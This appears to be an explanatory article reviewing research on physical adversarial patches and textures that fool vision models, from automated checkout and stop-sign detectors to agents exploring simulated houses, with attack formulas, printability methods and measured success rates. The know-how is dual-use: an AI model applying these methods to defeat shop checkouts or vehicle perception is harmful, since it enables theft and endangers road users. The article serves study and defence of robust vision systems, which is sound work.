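# Physical Adversarial Attacks on Embodied Agents, Automated Checkout and Deployed Vision Systems

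## What is a physical adversarial attack?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object or a place that makes a computer vision model misread camera images of it. The change can be a sticker, a poster, a texture or a sign. The attacker alters only what is in front of the camera, not the software or the image files. Such attacks are relevant to shops, cars and robots because strangers can often reach the things their cameras film.

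In one physical attack, described in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) printed small patterned stickers on a laser printer, put them on four products and photographed the products from a range of angles and distances. They submitted the photographs to Taobao and JD, two of the world's largest online shopping platforms, which can recognise products in pictures. Milk was labelled as decorations and a plastic cup as aluminium foil. The stickers reduced accuracy from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. The team had designed the pattern using its own model, without access to either company's model.

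That is a large effect for a small piece of coloured paper. Still, both platforms identified the product correctly in more than half of the photographs with stickers. They were also only stand-ins for a shop's checkout, which may weigh the goods as well.

### Adversarial examples and patches

The sticker turned a photograph into an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Vision models also make mistakes on blurred or cluttered pictures, but an adversarial example comes from a search for a change that causes a mistake. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term, compared random noise with computed changes on images of handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified,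 while computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a trained model while it is in use. Poisoning attacks tamper with the data or code used to train a model, which requires access that a shopper or passer-by lacks.

An adversarial patch is a small visible region, printable as a sticker, whose pattern an attacker has optimised to cause errors. In the checkout paper Liu and colleagues write its effect on an image as

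x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel, x′ is the altered image, and δ (delta) is the patch. M is a mask the same size as the image, with 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term vanishes where M is 1, so pixels under the patch take their values from δ, while all other pixels keep their original values.

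A patch replaces part of the scene and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the earliest attacks on image models changed pixels all over the image, each by an amount too small for people to notice. In the digital tests of the checkout patch, the pattern filled a 32-by-32-pixel square in a 512-by-512-pixel image, less than 0.4% of the area.

A pattern that works on only one photograph of a milk carton has little practical use, since the next photograph will differ. An attacker would prefer a universal patch, which works on many objects, scenes or tasks without being recomputed for each. If F is the model and x′ is the image x with the patch added, the patch must make F(x′) ≠ F(x) for almost all images x that the model will process. Researchers call an attack untargeted if any wrong answer is enough, and targeted if it must produce a particular wrong answer, which is usually harder.

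### How an attacker computes the pattern

Attackers compute these patterns by adapting gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. During training, a program measures the network's error on training images with a loss function, calculates how the loss would change if each internal weight moved slightly (the list of these slopes is the gradient), and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and instead calculates how the loss would change if each pixel of the input changed slightly.

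The simplest version takes a single step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give it as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where y is the correct label, J(x, y) is the loss, ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε sets how far each pixel moves on its scale from 0 to 255. The sign function keeps only the direction. A pixel value goes up by ε if raising it increases the loss, and down by ε if raising it reduces the loss. None of these steps matters much alone, but a photograph holds hundreds of thousands of pixel values and all of them now push the same way. Deep networks are not peculiar in this respect: *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which are far simpler, have the same weakness.

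A universal patch takes many steps and many images. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, look for the patch that maximises an average, which in the notation above is

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch δ and pastes it into image x at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the model assigns to ŷ, the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over randomly drawn images, locations and transformations. To optimize the patch, a program pastes it into a batch of photographs, runs the model, computes the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, adjusts them and repeats. Because the background, position and tilt change in every round, the average can keep rising only if the pattern works across all of them. Attackers who plan to print the patch usually add terms for ink and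 lighting.

Brown and colleagues suspect that a small patch can outweigh everything else in a picture because image classification allows only one correct label, even when a photograph contains several things. On this account, the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Their control experiment fits this conjecture, since a picture of an actual toaster pasted into the scene produced the label "toaster" much less often than the computed patch did.

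### What the attacker has to know

Following a gradient in this way requires access to the model's parameters. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack, and an attack without it is called a black-box attack. NIST also describes gray-box attacks, where, for instance, the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. A thief in a shop is normally limited to black-box attacks.

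An attacker can get round this obstacle by querying the target repeatedly and inferring from its outputs which changes help. Alternatively, the attacker can optimise the patch on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning it also succeeds against the target. The stickers in the Taobao and JD test worked by transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between models, even networks trained on separate sets of images. The effect varied widely among their digit classifiers, where examples computed for one model produced error rates of 2% to 87% on another. White-box results are best taken as the worst case for the defender, which is NIST's main reason for studying them. Black-box results are better evidence of what a printed attack can do when the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model.

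An attacker with enough time can also make a better surrogate by training it on the target's outputs. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) call such a surrogate a shadow model in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, and their patches worked clearly better when made with one than with an unrelated surrogate. But their shadow model came from the same family of detectors as the target, which may explain part of the gain.

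### From image files to stop signs

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. NIST's history includes work from 2004 on messages that evaded spam filters. In 2013 two groups, including Szegedy and colleagues, independently applied gradient methods to the problem. Szegedy's group made barely perceptible changes to a series of unrelated photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. But the attacker in these experiments had to input an image file to the model.

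In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues dropped that condition by printing adversarial images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and giving the photographs to the classifier. With ε at 16, the classifier labelled 36% of these photographs correctly, compared with 80% of the photographs of unaltered prints. Subtler alterations more often lost their effect when printed and photographed.

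Later attacks placed objects in a real scene. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result, since they had optimised the patch on five classifiers, including this one. The patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

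In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, where they could pass for graffiti. A classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The team had built the classifier itself and gave it images already cropped to the sign.

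### Detectors and the three attack goals

The crop mattered because a classifier only labels the picture it is given, while a camera over a shelf or behind a windscreen generally needs an object detector, which has to find the objects as well as name them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs of this type failed against two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that attacking a detector is a very different task, because a detector has to find its own bounding boxes and the pattern has to work at many scales and angles.

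In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe the detection process that an attacker must defeat in YOLO v2. The detector divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has coordinates, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a class score for each of 80 kinds of object. The program multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a box with an objectness score of 0.2 survives only if its highest class score is at least 0.5. A final step removes boxes that largely overlap. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, but it also produces an objectness score and class scores.

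An attacker can change these scores to cause different errors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, a creating attack makes it report an absent object, and an altering attack makes it misclassify an object. The table shows the quantity that Na and colleagues minimise for each attack, where *obj* is the objectness score, *cls* is a class score and *target* is the score of the attacker's chosen class.

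| Attack | Quantity to minimise | Possible result in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | the largest obj × cls | goods leave without a charge |
| Creating | 1 − the largest (obj × target) | the stock count includes products that are not there |
| Altering | the largest cls of any other class + 2 × (1 − target) | the customer pays the wrong price |

Hiding an object requires pushing every box around it below the threshold, since a single remaining box would reveal it. Creating a false object takes only one box, but both of that box's scores must rise. Altering an object's class is the most delicate, because the box must stay in place while the true class's score falls and the false class's score rises from almost zero. Na and colleagues therefore doubled the weight of the term for the false class. Altering still succeeded least often in their physical tests, and hiding most often. When the surrogate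 model was unrelated to the target, creating and altering barely worked.

The 2018 stop-sign experiments focused on hiding the sign from object detectors. With an adversarial poster over the sign, YOLO v2 missed it in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, so the claim in the earlier title, which was qualified with "currently", no longer held. The same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues noted that they had attacked a detector in isolation, whereas a car would combine it with other processing and would probably act on a majority of frames. *AdvScene* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended physical attacks to clothing, camouflage and three-dimensional objects.

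### When the target can move

All of these models label whatever picture arrives. An embodied agent perceives through its own sensors and acts, so its actions change what it perceives next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, put the difference into symbols. Against a still image I, the attacker needs one altered version, close to the original, for which F(I_adv) ≠ y. For an agent in a simulated house, the image at time t is

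I_t = R(x, c_t)

where x is a three-dimensional object, c_t stands for the conditions at that moment, such as camera position and light, and R is the renderer that turns the scene into a picture. The attacker alters x. The agent's own path largely determines c_t, and the altered object has to mislead the model over a whole set of time steps.

These agents also answer from a memory of past views, so one misleading frame may not be enough to fool them, and the object in question may not be the best one to alter. If someone asks the agent which room the chessboard is in, the evidence for "living room" comes mostly from the sofa and laptop nearby. Liu and colleagues changed those objects to get a wrong answer.

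An embodied agent also acts on what it sees. If it misreads one view, it may turn the wrong way and take its next images from the wrong place. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how perception errors can spread and grow, from a misclassified object to faulty reasoning, an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. It also treats lasting memory as a separate target, since a corrupted record can cause the same unsafe behaviour repeatedly. Movement might also help the agent recover, if a step to one side gives it a view in which the adversarial pattern fails. Experiments are needed to show which happens more often, but *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) still described research on attacks against navigating agents as relatively limited.

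## What must a printed pattern survive to fool a camera?

An optimised patch starts as an image file. A printer turns the file into ink, light reflects off the ink, and a lens, a sensor and software turn that light back into numbers that a model can process. Each step changes the pattern. The physical gap is the difference between an attack's success on digital images and its success when the patch is printed and filmed.

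### From the file to the model's input

A pattern must first survive being printed. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) began by attacking face recognition systems with image files in which they had altered the whole face. These attacks always worked, and they changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times as much, so the team switched to boldly patterned spectacle frames.

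Some of the printing error is predictable, because printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed vehicle-roof decals to fool overhead cameras. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median colour shift was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived difference, where a shift of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

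Lighting then changes the brightness and contrast of the print. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on road signs, approximate this as

P_relit = αP + β

where P is the patch, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. In dim or hazy light α is small, so the colours of the pattern move closer together and the model has less to respond to. The camera's exposure has a similar effect, but it can also destroy information outright: an overexposed area turns uniformly white, and no pattern remains there. A camera with automatic exposure may also darken the patch because of a bright window elsewhere in the picture.

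A printed pattern looks narrower when the camera views it from the side. At 60 degrees from head-on, a flat patch appears half as wide, and a glossy one may also reflect a lamp into the lens.

For distance there is a simple rule, which comes from treating the camera as a pinhole:

width in pixels = f · S / Z

A patch of width S at distance Z from the camera appears fS/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a patch 10 cm wide spans 100 pixels at 1 m, 20 at 5 m and 2 at 50 m. If the patch is square, the total number of pixels carrying the pattern falls from 10,000 to 400 to 4. Four pixels can show at most four colours, too few to reproduce a detailed pattern. To span 20 pixels at 50 m, the patch would have to be a metre wide. Many detectors also shrink the frame before processing it. Reducing an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the 10 cm patch at 5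 m less than 7 pixels wide.

Fine detail is the first thing a printed pattern loses, because several printed dots can merge into one image pixel. Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of dots per pixel in each direction as R · g / s, where R is the number of dots across the decal, s is its width in metres and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, also in metres. Their decals had 256 dots across 2 m, and each pixel covered 5.6 cm, so about seven dots in each direction merged into one pixel. They therefore blurred the decal during optimisation so that the pattern would not depend on detail the camera would lose.

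Movement blurs the pattern further, along the direction of travel. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) compares simulated and real videos of robots, and attributes the weaker attacks in the real videos to clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion. Even a stationary camera adds noise. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares consecutive captures of an unchanged scene and finds that most pixels differ, 72% of them in one comparison.

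The camera's software then sharpens, denoises and colour-balances the image, and every manufacturer does this differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that these differences strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, so a patch tuned on one phone may fail on another. Finally, JPEG and video compression save space mainly by discarding fine variation, which may remove what remains of a delicate pattern.

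### Three standard remedies

The most important remedy is to include these distortions in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation, or EOT. It looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term is essentially the average that Brown and colleagues maximised for their toaster patch, with ŷ again the attacker's label and t a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or added noise. The second term penalises visible differences d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The patch objective has no such term because a patch does not have to look like what it covers.

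For three-dimensional objects, the transformation renders the object in a random pose. Athalye and colleagues first tested 200 adversarial objects in simulation, where a classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of poses on average. They then added camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors to the transformations, 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59%. These were white-box attacks on a classifier. A wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object.

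The second remedy keeps the optimiser away from colours that the printer cannot produce. Sharif and colleagues define a non-printability score for a pixel of colour p̂:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, multiplied over every colour p in the printable set P

If a pixel's colour p̂ matches any printable colour, one factor in the product is zero, so the pixel's score is zero. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. To find P, the set of printable colours, the team printed a palette and photographed it, then reduced more than 10,000 printable colours to 30 representative ones to save computation.

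The third is total variation loss, which penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern r with pixel values r_{i,j}, it is

TV(r) = Σ √[ (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² ]

Total variation (TV), the sum of colour differences between neighbouring pixels, is small when colours change gradually, and such patterns survive blur and distance better. An attacker usually minimises the attack loss + κ₁ · TV + κ₂ · NPS, where NPS is the non-printability score and κ₁ and κ₂ are weights. Na and colleagues included both penalties when they made patches for unmanned stores.

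Sharif and colleagues tested printed eyeglass frames on three people under conditions that were easy for the attacker, in a room without outside windows and at a fixed distance from the camera. In image files, frames of this kind had succeeded in every attempted impersonation against the same two networks. When worn, they succeeded in at least 87% of photographs for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, but in only about 16% for the other two.

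*AdvScene* tested patches in digital reconstructions of real scenes and found that EOT widened the range of views in which a patch worked, while the non-printability score and total variation mainly affected how printable and smooth it was. But those comparisons used unprinted patches, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from printable colours. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues found that total variation did increase the distance at which their printed signs worked.

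A restricted palette does not always weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues optimised some decals with colours measured from their printer and others with evenly spaced screen colours, keeping 17 other settings the same. In simulation, the decals with measured colours were more successful against three of six segmentation models (which label every pixel) and less successful against two of four detectors.

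Recent attackers often measure the distortion instead of guessing it. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robots, photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to predict how each printed colour will appear on camera. The 2025 end-to-end paper optimises the pattern in the real scene, using a projector to display each new version and a camera to record it. The attacker then doesn't need to model the distortions, but has to spend time at the scene with the equipment, which would be hard to do unnoticed in a shop.

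### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Before these remedies were common, researchers could reasonably doubt that physical attacks mattered for a moving camera. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the images to fool the detector YOLO. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by their iterative method and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, the alterations had almost no effect, and YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

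They also drove towards altered signs fixed to a real stop sign, and YOLO rarely made a mistake. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over many frames would still recognise the sign.

The A4 test had a weak baseline because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m too, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. An attack on a sign classifier worked better at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, probably because its pattern was coarser, so distance does not always help the defender. The team computed every attack for a single view, without modelling changes in angle or distance. They acknowledged this limit and asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions. The printed turtle was a partial answer, but it fooled a classifier, not a detector.

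Lu's group replied to Eykholt's stop signs in October 2017. For *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu's group explained that the classifier Eykholt's team had fooled was given images cropped tightly to the sign, which removed most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern lands in a different position within the box each time. The classifier's images were also just 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker needed to change fewer pixels. Lu's group claimed only that no one had yet shown that detectors could be fooled this way, not that they were immune.

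Two months later the same group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which demonstrated patterns that did.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues replied with results that partly confirmed the sceptics' reasoning. Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. They then placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of optimisation and minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also replaced their earlier smoothing penalty with total variation. They filmed the sign while approaching it from 30 feet (about 9 m). Besides the full poster, they tested two rectangular stickers, which hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Against Faster R-CNN, which they had not optimised for, the stickers succeeded in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. The attack failed in poor light, at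 long range or at sharp angles, because the camera lost the detail of the pattern.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) independently attacked Faster R-CNN, with changes that a person would probably notice. Together, these experiments show that attacks computed for one view usually fail when the camera moves, as Lu and colleagues found, but that attacks computed over many views can fool a detector at short range if the attacker accepts a conspicuous pattern. They do not establish whether such attacks can fool a whole car.

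### Measuring the gap

Videos of a single sign are too small a sample to show how often such attacks work. REAP was the first large benchmark to address this. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 signs from street photographs and calculated how a patch would look on each, using a perspective transformation and the lighting formula above. They checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of 11 real signs, with and without a patch, in four scenes and lighting conditions. The attacker had white-box access and made one patch for each class of sign.

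For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a simpler type of simulation, common in earlier papers, that pastes one clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table shows how often a patch made a detector miss or mislabel a sign it had previously recognised. The results are for the version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 shapes and sizes.

| Patch | Detector | Simple simulation | REAP |
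|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 × 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Realistic rendering roughly halved the success of the small patch but reduced that of the large pair much less. The large pair is about the size of the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used. The simple simulation was also a poor guide to which signs were most vulnerable. Lighting mattered more than geometry, and leaving out the lighting step raised success by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation should in principle have prepared the patch for realistic lighting, but it made almost no difference.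 REAP is still a digital test, though, and has no separate model of the printer.

*AdvScene*, published in May 2026, compares digital predictions with real prints. It attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each scene about 305 times. It also reconstructed each scene in three dimensions, added the same patch digitally, and rendered the result from each photograph's estimated camera position. As a baseline, it pasted a flat, geometrically transformed patch onto the same views. The target was a white-box classifier.

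Overall, the printed patches succeeded in 45.3% of photographs, close to the 46.0% predicted by the reconstruction and the 51.7% predicted by the flat overlay, but large errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. Within 1 m and at more than 45 degrees, the real patches succeeded in 0.2% of photographs, while the overlay predicted 59.9%. Beyond 3 m and nearly head-on, they succeeded in 24.7%, while the overlay predicted 13.9% and the reconstruction 42.2%. Between 1 and 3 m, the real patches worked slightly better at more than 45 degrees than head-on, so their success did not fall steadily with angle. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a patch will work on a particular camera in a particular place.

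Some printed patches keep working across a wide range of conditions. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports that its patch, which hides vehicles from detectors that use visible and infrared light, works at distances of 10 to 100 m and viewing angles of up to 50 degrees. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken at 3, 6 and 9 m under five levels of light, and found that patches could still fool an undefended detector under varied conditions.

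Any object stuck on a vehicle hides part of it, which can itself cause a detector to fail. To isolate the effect of the pattern, Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with an unoptimised design of the same size. In simulation, one of their decals made the detector RetinaNet miss 5.3% of the vehicles it had previously found, while the unoptimised design made it miss 3.4%. Against one segmentation model, the pattern clearly accounted for most of the failures, with a failure rate of 66.7% compared with 17.3% for the unoptimised design.

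They then printed decals, put them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. Under the pinhole rule, scaling size and distance together leaves an object's size in the image unchanged. None of the printed decals succeeded, but zero successes in n trials still allow a true success rate of up to 1 − α^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. Their upper bound was 13.3%, which corresponds to 21 trials without a success at 95% confidence. Because the simulated rate of 12.1% was below that bound, the experiment was too small to tell whether printing had destroyed the attack or the attack had been weak from the start. Earlier work on overhead cameras is also divided. Of three physical studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite, one found that its patches still worked on real cars, while the other two found a large gap or concluded that the real threat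 may be smaller than previously thought.

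## How can altered furniture mislead an agent that explores a house?

An agent that explores a house chooses its own path, so an attacker can't be sure which views its camera will record. Liu and colleagues describe their 2020 paper, *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, as the first study of adversarial attacks on such agents. They changed the surface patterns of furniture in simulated houses but ran no trial in a real one. After the change, an agent that had answered 40% to 50% of its questions correctly answered 3% to 6% correctly.

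### Embodied question answering

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta et al., 2017) introduced the task these agents perform. The agent starts at a random spot in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has a single first-person camera and no map. To answer, it has to find the car, which is probably in the garage, and look at it.

The houses come from House3D, which lets an agent move through interiors that people designed with an online tool. The dataset, EQA-v1, contains four types of question: which room an object is in, what colour it is, what colour it is in a named room, and what is on, above, below or next to it. Das and colleagues left out questions with very predictable answers, such as which room contains the refrigerator. The release that Liu's team used has 8,985 questions about 774 houses, and the 58 test houses do not appear in the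 training data.

Each test starts the agent 10, 30 or 50 actions away from the object in question, which in Liu's results averages about 1.2, 2.9 and 5.7 m. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) point out in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* that an agent starting from either of the two longer distances usually cannot see the object at first.

Liu's team computed its question-answering attacks against PACMAN-RL+Q, an agent that Das's team had built. The agent has a planner network, which picks a direction and keeps a memory of earlier decisions, and a controller network, which sets how many times to repeat the move, up to five. When the planner stops the agent, an answering network takes the last five camera images, weights each by its relevance to the question and assigns a probability to every possible answer. An attacker who wants a wrong answer therefore needs to control only what the agent sees in those five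 images.

### Choosing the views to attack

The attack starts from a recorded walk. If H is the set of recent views and y is the correct answer, the attacker tries to minimise

L_adv = P(y | H)

which is the probability that the agent assigns to the correct answer.

Some views contribute more to this probability than others. A view of a blank wall probably contributes little. Liu and colleagues measure the contribution of each view with a step they call trajectory attention, which gives view t the weight

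w_t = max(0, Σₙ (1/uv) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂P(y | H) / ∂Zⁿᵢⱼ)

Here Zⁿ is a feature map, a u × v grid of numbers recording how strongly the network responds to one kind of pattern at each place in view t. The derivative measures how much the probability of the correct answer would change if the response at grid position (i, j) increased slightly. The formula averages these derivatives over the grid, sums the averages across all feature maps and replaces a negative total with zero. A view therefore has weight only if its contents support the correct answer. The team then rescales the weights using their mean and variance and keeps the K views with the highest weights, where K is 3 in the main experiments.

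The attack alters the objects that appear in those views. If φ_m stands for the surface properties of object m, its update combines the gradients from the chosen views S_k:

Δφ_m = Σₖ 1(object m appears in S_k) · w̄_k · ∇L_adv

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the object is in the view and 0 otherwise, and w̄_k is the rescaled weight. An object that appears in several influential views gets a contribution from each. The optimiser then applies the change in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely.

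### Sending gradients through a renderer

In the attacks on still images, the attacker could calculate directly how each pixel of the patch affected the model. Liu's team instead had to change a texture, the picture wrapped around a three-dimensional object. The dataset's ordinary renderer uses the texture to produce the agent's camera image, but it does not produce gradients.

A differentiable renderer, as *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) defines it, can also pass gradients back from the image to the scene. Liu's team used one from Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*. It represents each object as a mesh of small triangles and calculates how the image depends on the triangles' corners and textures. In ordinary rendering each pixel takes its colour from the nearest triangle. When an edge moves slightly, a pixel either keeps its colour or jumps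 to another, so there is no useful slope to follow, and Kato's renderer supplies an approximate one. The chain rule then links the agent's answer to the furniture:

∂L/∂φ = Σ (∂L/∂I) · (∂I/∂φ), summed over the pixels I of the image

The agent's network supplies the first factor and the renderer supplies the second.

The full loss is

L = E_c[ L_adv + λ · L_per ]

where L_per measures the visible difference between the original and altered objects, and λ is 1. The average runs over viewing conditions c, in the manner of expectation over transformation. For each object, the team used five camera positions one metre away, spread over a half circle.

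To keep the change subtle, the attacker also may not shift any colour value in the agent's 224 × 224 image by more than 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. For questions about colour, this rules out simply painting a white mirror black. In one test, the team altered a mirror and a table within this limit, and the agent wrongly answered that the white mirror was black.

### How far performance fell

The table shows how often PACMAN-RL+Q answered correctly. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with two 2019 methods for static 3D scenes, MeshAdv and one by Zeng and colleagues. All three attacks were white-box.

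| Condition | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered house | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

The scores in unaltered houses are less impressive than they look. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that never sees the house. It finds the most similar question in the training data and gives that question's most common answer. The program was right 48.45% of the time, and all but six of the 933 test questions also occur in the training data. PACMAN-RL+Q did worse than this program when it started 30 or 50 steps away. Altered textures could not affect the program's answers, because it uses no images. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) reported a similar score, 48.8%,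 for a model that received only the text of the question.

Under attack, the agent scored between 3% and 6%. Always giving the most common answer in the dataset would be right 17.15% of the time, and an agent that simply couldn't see might be expected to do at least that well. The lower scores suggest that the textures pushed the agent towards wrong answers, as the loss function was designed to make them do.

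Liu's team also attacked an embodied visual recognition agent, which starts near a partly hidden object and can move to see it better before naming it. The attack reduced the agent's accuracy from 89.91% to 18.32%. In one scene, the team altered a dog, a book, a desk, a vase and a carpet, and the agent failed to recognise an unaltered stereo set.

For navigation, the team chose textures to make the agent stop early. Starting 50 steps from its target, PACMAN-RL+Q normally finished 1.86 m closer, but in the altered houses it finished only 0.10 m closer. Its closest approach averaged 5.33 m from the target, compared with 1.99 m in unaltered houses. From 30 steps away, it finished 0.39 m farther from the target than it started. From 10 steps away, the attack barely changed where the agent finished, because it was already close. The two static methods had almost no effect on its progress at any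 starting distance.

### Why the sofa matters more than the chessboard

An agent asked which room the chessboard is in can still use the sofa and laptop as evidence if only the chessboard has been altered. Liu and colleagues tested how much such surroundings matter by comparing attacks on one object with attacks on all the objects in the chosen views, from 30 steps away. On questions about rooms and neighbouring objects, accuracy was 28.51% when one object was altered and 4.67% when all were. On questions about colour, the figures were 9.88% and 3.56%. (The paper calls these numbers attack success rates, but they fit its argument only if they are the agent's remaining accuracy.) Consistent with this result, maps of the agent's attention highlight the surroundings for questions about location and mainly the object itself for questions about colour.

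The comparison is imperfect because the limit of 32 applies to each pixel, not to the number of pixels changed. Altering five objects changes more of the image than altering one, and the larger area alone might strengthen the attack. But a larger area should also strengthen the attack on colour questions, where the gain was only about 6 percentage points, compared with 24 for questions about location and neighbouring objects. Accuracy on colour questions had less room to fall, so this difference suggests but does not prove that area is not the whole explanation. The attack grew stronger up to about five objects, roughly the most the agent could see in three views.

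Altering textures also reduced the agent's accuracy more than altering shapes did. From 30 steps away, accuracy fell to 4.26% with altered textures and 27.14% with altered shapes. For people, altered shapes were harder to recognize. Liu's team asked online workers to name 30 objects from pictures, with ten workers judging each version. They correctly named 83.3% of the objects with altered textures and 32.7% of those with altered shapes. The workers were not asked whether the objects looked odd, so the test does not show that a resident would overlook retextured furniture.

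### New questions, other agents and another renderer

The team computed each set of textures for a particular question and walk, then used 99 questions in five houses to test whether the textures also worked for other questions and starting points. From 30 steps away, the agent's accuracy was 42.68% in unaltered houses and 3.98% with the textures on the original question and walk. With the same textures, accuracy was still only 8.13% when the team asked a different question about the same object, and 7.26% when the agent started somewhere else. Nearly half of the new starting points were in a different room.

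An attacker therefore does not need to predict the agent's exact route. One likely reason is that the agent answers from its last five images, and different routes to the same object tend to end with similar views. But these results do not show that the textures work for questions about other objects, since every new question was about an object the attack had already targeted.

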